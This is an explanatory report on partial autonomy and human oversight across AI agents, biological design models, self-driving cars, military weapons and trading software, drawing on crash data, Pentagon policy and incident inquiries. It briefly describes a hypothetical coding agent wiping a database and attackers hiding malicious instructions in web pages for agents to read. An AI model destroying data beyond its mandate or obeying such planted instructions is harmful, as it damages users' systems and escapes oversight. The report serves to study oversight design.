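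Suppose two agents each succeed at 60% of tasks alone, but when the same user approves their actions, the first succeeds at 62% and the second at 90%. Approval barely helps the first agent, so its deployer might do better to give the reviewer a larger role or restrict the agent to other tasks. Testers would have to use realistic reviewers, since a simulated user who never misses an error would make approval look more effective than it is.

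*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), by Peter Cihon and co-authors, scores an agent by inspecting its orchestration code without running it. This code is the part of the scaffold that determines what happens between one model reply and the next. The scores cover the impact the agent can have, which depends on its available actions and its environment, and the oversight that people have over it.

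They demonstrated the method on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source software for building agents. An inspector can find much of the necessary information in its settings. One setting determines whether the program asks a person for input at every turn, only when it is about to finish, or never. Another determines whether code that the model writes runs in an isolated container or directly on the user's machine. An agent that never asks for input and runs code directly has more autonomy, in this sense, than one with the opposite settings, even if both use the same model.

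Code inspection takes few resources and carries no risk of an agent doing damage during the test. It would also catch the careless agent that the assisted evaluation misses, because inspectors can see in the code that a request for approval is missing, however badly the agent performs.

The main limit of inspecting code is that it shows what a system is allowed to do but not how it behaves in practice. Two agents with identical code can ask for help at very different rates if the model decides when to ask. Users can loosen permissions after the inspection, and a company that runs its scaffold on its own servers might not show anyone the code. Inspectors would therefore also need test runs to count how often the agent acts without asking.

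### Narrow models in biology

Some narrow scientific models call for careful evaluation, although general agents get most of the attention. The main examples are biological design models. Some learn from large collections of protein or DNA sequences and propose new ones, while others predict a protein's shape or how a change would affect it. They can excel at these tasks and be unable to do anything else. They also have very little autonomy, because a scientist has to pose the problem, choose among the outputs and test them in a laboratory.

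A time horizon doesn't apply to such a model, since it doesn't carry out tasks of varying length. Developers usually check its predictions against laboratory measurements other scientists have already made. To assess risk, evaluators also ask whether the same skill would help someone cause harm, who can get the model, and how much expertise it takes to use. They can't make something dangerous just to test it, so they rely on harmless stand-ins and expert judgement, which leave more uncertainty than a software test does.

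The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, uses the second method. It rated 57 tools on how relevant their abilities are to misuse and how mature and accessible they are. It placed 13 in its highest category, and most of those were openly available. Ratings of this kind help people decide which tools need closer testing, but they don't measure how much a tool would help anyone.

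Developers can also test whether a precaution worked. Brixi and colleagues (2025) left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data for their DNA model, Evo 2. They then tested the model on such viruses and found that it performed poorly, as they had intended. That result applies to the model as released, but anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so an evaluator also needs to consider how long the poor performance would last.

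The assessment changes when a general model operates the specialised ones. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins through reasoning and code. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Many drugs must bind, or stick, to a chosen molecule to work. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to each of the five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a summary by UA.News.

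That 11%, like the 78% on CORE-Bench, is the score of a combination of parts. To learn what each part contributes, testers can set the same harmless design problem for the general model alone, for an expert using the specialised tools, and for the general model with those tools. It would also help to include people without training in biology, because part of the case for treating a narrow model as low-risk has been that only specialists could use it well. That argument is weaker if a general model can choose the tool, prepare its input and interpret the result.

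An evaluator who tests the two models separately could miss this. The narrow one might look safe because it is hard to use, and the general one because its own designs are mediocre. Legal definitions based on generality could miss it too if they cover only the general model. However, a general model offered through a company's service can refuse requests, and the company can monitor its use, which the makers of a downloadable design tool can't do. Tests should include these safeguards, but they offer little protection if users can connect the same tools to a general model running on their own computers.

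## The road record of partly and fully automated cars

Tests can only estimate how often a system will fail once people rely on it. For cars, there is also a record of real failures, because police, insurers and regulators were counting crashes long before cars could steer themselves. There is plenty of data on Level 2, where the driver supervises throughout, and almost none on Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car asks for help. Only one company has published good data on Level 4, where the car needs no driver within set limits.

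### When the driver supervises

Level 2 systems keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Most of the evidence on whether they prevent crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Cars with these systems usually also have automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is near. To separate the effects of the two, the studies described in IIHS (2024) compare cars of the same model that have different features.

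In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce claims further, and BMW's system made no statistically significant difference either. In an earlier HLDI analysis of the Tesla Model S, which IIHS described in 2018, the only benefit of adding Autopilot was fewer collision claims, which cover damage to the insured driver's own car.

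Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then studied crashes that police had recorded in 17 states. At first, her results looked much better for Nissan's system.

| Features of the Rogue | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with Rogues without crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic braking | 49% fewer |
| The same, plus cruise control that keeps a distance | 54% fewer |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% fewer |

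Cicchino doubted that ProPILOT Assist had caused the extra reduction, because the reduction was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have decent headlights, which reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with poor ones.

IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because neither the claims nor the police records show whether the system was on when the car crashed. If drivers use the system in situations that would normally account for a tenth of their crashes, and it prevents 30% of those, total crashes would fall by only 3%, which a study could easily miss. A system that caused 30% more crashes while it was on would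 be just as hard to detect. The cars were also five to eleven years old, so newer systems may perform differently.

### Why raw crash counts mislead

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of cars using Level 2 or higher automation. Most of the Level 2 reports concern Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. A fair comparison would divide crashes by miles driven, but companies don't have to report their miles.

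Drivers mostly use Level 2 systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A crash rate for those miles will look good next to an average for all roads, even if the system prevents no crashes.

Differences in reporting rules can reverse the result of a comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, so a driverless car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. Human drivers report much less, and around half of all crashes in the United States, including about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police.

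Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports on Level 4 cars from 2021 to 2024 for *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study. They removed duplicates, incidents on private land and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 22% of these to the police.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Its cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver during the study. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

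| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes among the 736 | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Only those a person might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |

The lower rate is fairer, although it depends on the researchers' judgement. Their count of 64 includes 39 doubtful cases, which works against Waymo.

Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when the rates use different units. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure makes its cars look worse than they are.

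*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage and can include every company that reports. But the mix can't show how safe a car is. Front-to-rear collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% in its estimate for human drivers, yet Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers do. Their share is higher because the gap between Waymo and human drivers is even larger for other types, especially collisions at intersections.

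### How Level 3 reached the market and left it

Mercedes introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, drivers could edit emails or watch videos on German motorways at up to 60 km/h. If they did not take over when prompted, the car would come to a controlled stop. This precaution is sensible because drivers in handover experiments often responded within seconds but took much longer to steer steadily.

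Few journeys met the conditions for using these systems. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Drivers paid $2,500 a year on top of the cost of the hardware. In Germany, Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h, still well below normal motorway speeds.

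In early 2026, BMW and Mercedes dropped Level 3 from their updated models. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. A Mercedes spokesperson also said that customers gained little from the system. The spokesperson expected a more useful one within two or three years. Mercedes had by then ended its contract with the supplier of the system's lidar, a laser sensor that measures the car's surroundings.

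BMW's Level 2 replacement for its Level 3 system was cheaper and more useful. BMW had charged €6,000 for Level 3. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* gives an expected price of about €1,450 for the replacement, the same as in another BMW model. The replacement works at up to 130 km/h and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they have to keep watching the road.

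Liability also discouraged manufacturers because, according to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2. However, a jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Level 2 system. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited customer interest.

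These reasons are commercial and legal, and they don't show whether Level 3 was safe. So few people used it, mostly in slow traffic, that a crash rate would mean little. Manufacturers in China and North America still plan Level 3 cars, and international rules now permit such systems at up to 130 km/h in countries that adopt the rules. A version that worked at normal speeds might sell much better.

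### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compared their crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
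| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo estimated the human crash rates from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways (motorways). It gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy parts of a city have more crashes per mile. It raised the human rate only for injury crashes, to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

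Removing that last adjustment lowers the human rate to about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, which still leaves Waymo with 74% fewer injury crashes. The figure for serious injuries does not include this adjustment.

The geographical weighting probably matters more. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues' figure for the wider urban area is 1.27. Using the lower figure would reduce Waymo's advantage in San Francisco from 90% to about 47%. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because its taxis spend much of their time on difficult streets, but the estimated benefit depends heavily on it.

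The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo's cars improve on current traffic, but it can't show whether they drive better than a careful person. Waymo also can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, and the cities it studied have little snow.

Judging by insurance claims, newer vehicles explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars. Waymo took part in that research. Teoh and colleagues, who worked separately, used crash reports instead of insurance claims and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

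Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury assumes that people would otherwise have driven all the same miles. Teoh and colleagues warn that any traffic robotaxis add could reduce or even reverse the public benefit.

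These results don't extend to other companies. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported, but it didn't publish enough mileage data to calculate a reliable crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### The freeway closures of November 2026

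Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down.

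On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It had already paused them in May after similar incidents, and in June it reported more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the problem recurred.

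Waymo said the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company kept operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

Cars with a strong average safety record can still have a serious unsolved problem. Waymo's 82% figure comes from a comparison on surface streets, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safe on freeways. A car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone endangers the workers there but isn't counted in a crash rate, so California was right to act before a collision happened.

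The closures also show that a list of approved roads may not be enough to define a limited operating domain. Route 101 was on the list, but a construction crew had temporarily made part of it unsuitable for traffic, and each car had to recognise this for itself. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a weakness in their shared software. A software error can recur across a whole fleet, unlike most mistakes by individual drivers.

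### What remote staff do

Waymo's remote staff can help when one of its driverless cars has a problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" but not autonomous.

Remote staff could do two different jobs. In remote operation, a person elsewhere controls the car directly. In remote assistance, the person gives the car information or advice, such as which lane is open, while the software keeps driving. Assistance doesn't usually require anyone to react within a second or two, because a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself.

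NHTSA's crash data don't show how often remote staff helped driverless cars, or whether their help prevented crashes or caused them. Among the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, every driverless Waymo crash had "none" listed as the operator, although Waymo is known to use remote assistance. Every driverless Cruise crash had a remote person listed.

Waymo's safety record reflects both its cars and its remote staff. If a company expanded its fleet much faster than its support team, cars might wait longer for help, and performance could worsen without any change in the software. Regulators would need to know how many cars each remote worker supports and how often the cars request help. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA at least separate remote operation from remote assistance.

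### Whether the middle is the most dangerous place

The studies make different comparisons, so these records don't show that sharing control is dangerous and removing the driver is safe. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without crash avoidance features, but that figure includes the effects of emergency braking and better headlights. Waymo had 70% fewer than human drivers generally, but that comparison is between professionally managed taxis and everyone on the road.

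It is plausible but unproven that partly automated cars are more dangerous than both manually driven and fully automated ones. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that watching a Level 2 system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, and experiments support both concerns. But crash studies haven't found that Level 2 cars crash more often than similar cars without the system, and Level 3 cars have no useful crash record.

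Partial automation can be marketable. More than half of the new models for sale in 2023 offered Level 2, although the first Level 3 cars sold badly at their price and with their limits. Manufacturers can sell Level 2 widely partly because the driver keeps the legal responsibility. This gives them a commercial reason to prefer an arrangement that also leaves the driver with the dull job of watching. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act instead protects the person in the seat from many driving offences while an approved car drives itself.

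The clearest benefit in the Level 2 studies came from features that leave the driving to a person and act only in an emergency. These features make better use of person and machine, because the person stays busy driving while the machine watches constantly. This division of work is a better guide for designers than a rule to avoid intermediate levels of automation.

### Why software agents are harder to judge

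Waymo can choose its cities, avoid snow and withdraw its cars from all freeways within days. A coding assistant, however, may work on almost any project and run commands its developer never anticipated. Its deployer can restrict it to certain folders, tools and accounts, but the contents of those folders can still change unexpectedly, as a road can during construction.

Software agents also have no obvious equivalent of miles driven. Suppose an assistant completes 1,000 tasks of 200 commands each and wipes one database. Its failure rate is one per 1,000 tasks or one per 200,000 commands, and a company could advertise whichever looks better. Neither figure measures the damage the failure did.

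The count would miss many failures. A car crash usually leaves visible damage, but a fault in a program may stay hidden for months. In one experiment, people fixed only 39% of the hidden faults in an agent's code. These mistakes have no equivalent of a police report. There is also no good human benchmark, because few organisations record how often their programmers delete the wrong data.

Stopping safely is also harder for an AI agent than for a car. A car can often pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between the old system and the new one. Designers need a safe way to stop each kind of task, or a way to reverse the steps already taken.

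Companies could copy California's practice of acting on near misses. They could record every time someone blocks a harmful command or restores a file that an agent deleted, along with the number and type of tasks the agent attempted. These records would miss errors that nobody notices, but they could reveal a recurring fault before it causes an irreversible loss.

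## Weapons with partial autonomy in definition and in use

The levels of automation for cars describe how the driver and the system divide the driving, whereas the US military sorts weapons only by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. This makes the military's categories fairly clear, but some newer systems fit them badly, and people have killed the wrong people even when they selected the targets themselves.

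### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. Under the 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

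| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Weapon, while a person can stop it | An air defence system in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Weapon | A munition that searches for radars and strikes any it finds |

Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type, such as any tank of a certain model. Most other steps can be automatic. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

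The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is.

A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select its own targets, but semi-autonomous if the military *intends* it to engage only targets that an operator selects. A weapon that can select its own targets but is meant to engage only those an operator selects fits both definitions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons already in service are semi-autonomous only as a matter of policy. Commanders need approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but the switch may require only a change of settings.

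### What "appropriate" human judgment means

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise the judgment earlier, when deciding where and when to activate the weapon.

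Under the requirement, operators need training, easily understood displays and clear steps for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or prompt the operator for more input. But the requirement sets no minimum time for an operator to think, no limit on how many targets one person may supervise, and no required rate of catching errors. The right amount of human judgment probably differs between shooting down a missile and attacking a vehicle in a town, so some flexibility makes sense, but it leaves nearly everything to the officials who review the weapon.

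The Pentagon's directive bans no category of weapon, but it requires extra approvals for some. Even people close to the policy have misread it. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that outside campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the department thought autonomous weapons were forbidden.

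### Review and exemptions

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the military puts it into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

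Before development, reviewers check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they check that it has performed well in realistic tests, including against possible enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings requires a new review.

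Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attack and target equipment, not people. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made armed robots easier to develop. The last exemption covers non-lethal weapons that disable equipment without physical force, such as jammers. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

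The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on these waivers and for transparent reviews. Without published results, outsiders can't tell how often a review has stopped a weapon or changed its design.

The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, because a crew may be unable to approve every shot when dozens of missiles are arriving. But a supervisor also has the least time to notice a mistake in those conditions. The exemption covers weapons like the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

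### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its data showed the aircraft climbing steadily, as an airliner would. An operator had wrongly linked the airliner to a military identification signal, and others then reported information that fitted the mistake. The investigators pointed to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously fitting the evidence to the situation one expects. The displays also made it harder to tell that the aircraft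 was climbing, because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. The crew had to read it from smaller screens and work out for themselves how it was changing.

Two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq began when the Patriot air defence system mistook aircraft for missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed the pilot.

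The British inquiry into the first case found that the Tornado's identification system had probably failed and that the battery had poor communications with other units. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its course was changing.

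The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically, in a way suited to heavy missile attacks. But in the war, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system tracked all those flights and mistook just one in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

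Automation bias may help explain why the Patriot crew fired, but the crew of the *Vincennes* made their mistake even though their system gave them accurate data. People decided to fire in both cases, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner or the Tornado. More time and a better display of the evidence might have. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control and said this would require changes to the software, displays and training.

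### Weapons that search before they strike

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles an area, looks for a target and crashes into it. Some models send video to an operator who picks the target, which makes them semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy, developed around 1990, can detect a radar signal and dive on its source by itself. The people who launch it choose an area and a type of target. A type is not a specific target under the directive, so the Harpy would count as autonomous.

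Some ordinary homing missiles also search for their target near the end of their flight. The directive still treats them as semi-autonomous if crews fire them so that it is likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the sensor switches on. So the difference is partly how long the weapon searches and how large an area it covers.

Suppose that a civilian radar resembling the target appears in the search area once every ten hours on average. If such appearances are random, the chance of at least one during a search of t hours is

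1 − e^(−t/10)

This is about 0.08% for a missile that searches for 30 seconds and about 18% for a munition that circles for two hours. The people who launched them may have been equally careful, but the one who launched the munition had to predict much more.

A radio link lets the operator keep checking the weapon until an enemy jams the link. The weapon must then abort the attack, continue towards the last target the operator chose, or select a target without the operator. The former official in War on the Rocks cites jamming in the war between Russia and Ukraine as one reason armies need weapons that use AI. Armies will therefore be tempted to remove the operator when the weapon's surroundings are hardest to predict.

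### Software that recommends targets

Decision-support systems combine data such as drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages to suggest what or whom to attack, but they do not fire weapons. A person who accepts a suggestion has formally selected the target, so the weapon that carries out the attack can be semi-autonomous even if the person did little more than click.

In April 2024, the magazine *+972* published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to check each target independently. If the officers are right, human approval was mostly a formality.

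The US directive does not clearly cover such software. It lists pointing out possible targets as something a semi-autonomous weapon may do, but excludes systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that links sensors, targeting decisions and weapons as a weapon system itself. This would close the gap, but a broad version could also cover maps and databases that thousands of people use for other purposes. A narrower rule could cover only software that ranks or names targets, and require tests of how often it is wrong and how often reviewers notice its errors.

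### The 2026 dispute in Washington

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, objected to the pace. Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about a revision that would shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that he also asked how the new version would deal with targets recommended by AI. Tan thinks the definitions need updating but not replacing.

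The definitions also matter to suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in February and March as coercive and unprecedented. The company had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. It is unclear which weapons count as "fully autonomous". The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with no human supervisor, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. A ban on "fully autonomous" use might therefore not cover an air defence system that chooses its own targets under human supervision.

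The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define human judgment more precisely in its draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and keep a central record of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid using it in choosing nuclear targets.

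Such records might help investigators find out whether an operator had real evidence or only a recommendation. The draft doesn't settle how much time or information an operator needs. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed cutting by two-thirds. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. It is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law in time.

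The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. Many uncrewed weapons have a remote pilot and little autonomy, so the command's name covers more weapons than the directive's definition does. A single command could improve training and share lessons from accidents. It could also push for faster approvals, because its leaders would be accountable for how many weapons they deliver.

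### The treaty talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

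*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft's wording weakened overnight. A proposed protocol became "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m., the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report carried by ABC News gives the same outcome.

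More than 100 states had pushed for new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations to finish within a year. Supporters of new law argue that autonomous weapons could kill without human control or accountability, and that rules will be harder to agree on once the weapons are common. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from a text government experts had been drafting.

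Russia and the United States have long maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. That law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. But it doesn't specify how much a commander must know about what a munition might find after two hours of searching. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves the same question open. Both countries are developing such weapons and have an interest in remaining free to do so.

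States that support a treaty can also disagree widely over what it should ban. In a 2018 paper, China described the weapons that concerned it as having several features at once, including no human control at any stage and no way to stop them after launch. Under that definition, adding an off-switch to a weapon would be enough to exempt it from a ban.

Inspectors would struggle to enforce any ban that depends on whether a person or software selects the target. Two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator, and no army will readily show that software to its enemies. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, though neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties.

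### What civilian rules could borrow

The directive's focus on one decision would be useful for civilian AI. A company could require a person to select exactly which data a coding assistant deletes. Approving the deletion of "old test data" is like choosing a model of tank, because the assistant still decides which data fits that description. Approving a list of named folders is closer to choosing a particular formation.

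Civilian rules could also copy the requirement to review a system before it enters service and again after a substantial change. Moving an assistant from a separate copy of a database to the live one would count as such a change, because the assistant's surroundings would be different. Senior managers can't review every software update, so companies would have to reserve these reviews for actions that could do serious or permanent damage. The requirement that a system stop or ask again outside a set time and area would be easier to apply widely. For instance, an agent's permissions could expire after an hour.

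Civilian regulators should not copy the military's secrecy. Armed forces have reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses from enemies. Civilian systems face attackers too, such as people who hide malicious instructions in a web page for an agent to read, but customers and courts need to know how a medical or financial system fails. Commercial competition is also a much weaker reason to waive a review than the risk of losing a war.

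Armed forces have a chain of command, so they can train operators, restrict who uses a weapon and hold a commander responsible for it. A software company may know little about its users, who may never read the manual.

Victims have less protection when the operator is a state at war. The United States never admitted legal liability for Flight 655. In 1996, almost eight years after the attack, it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but only as part of a settlement with Iran.

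## Trading algorithms, flight controls and medical AI under existing rules

Some civilian industries already have rules for machines that do one job without step-by-step instruction. Stock markets have rules for trading algorithms, aviation for flight controls, and medicine for software that helps choose a treatment. Investigators have closely studied disasters in trading and aviation, so we can see which controls were missing and which failed.

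### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital traded out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The software was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges without anyone approving each one.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, traced the fault back nine years. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, says the firm stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether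 Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

From about 8 a.m. on launch day, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the reused marker started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after customers had all the shares they wanted. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, an average of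 nearly 19,000 per order.

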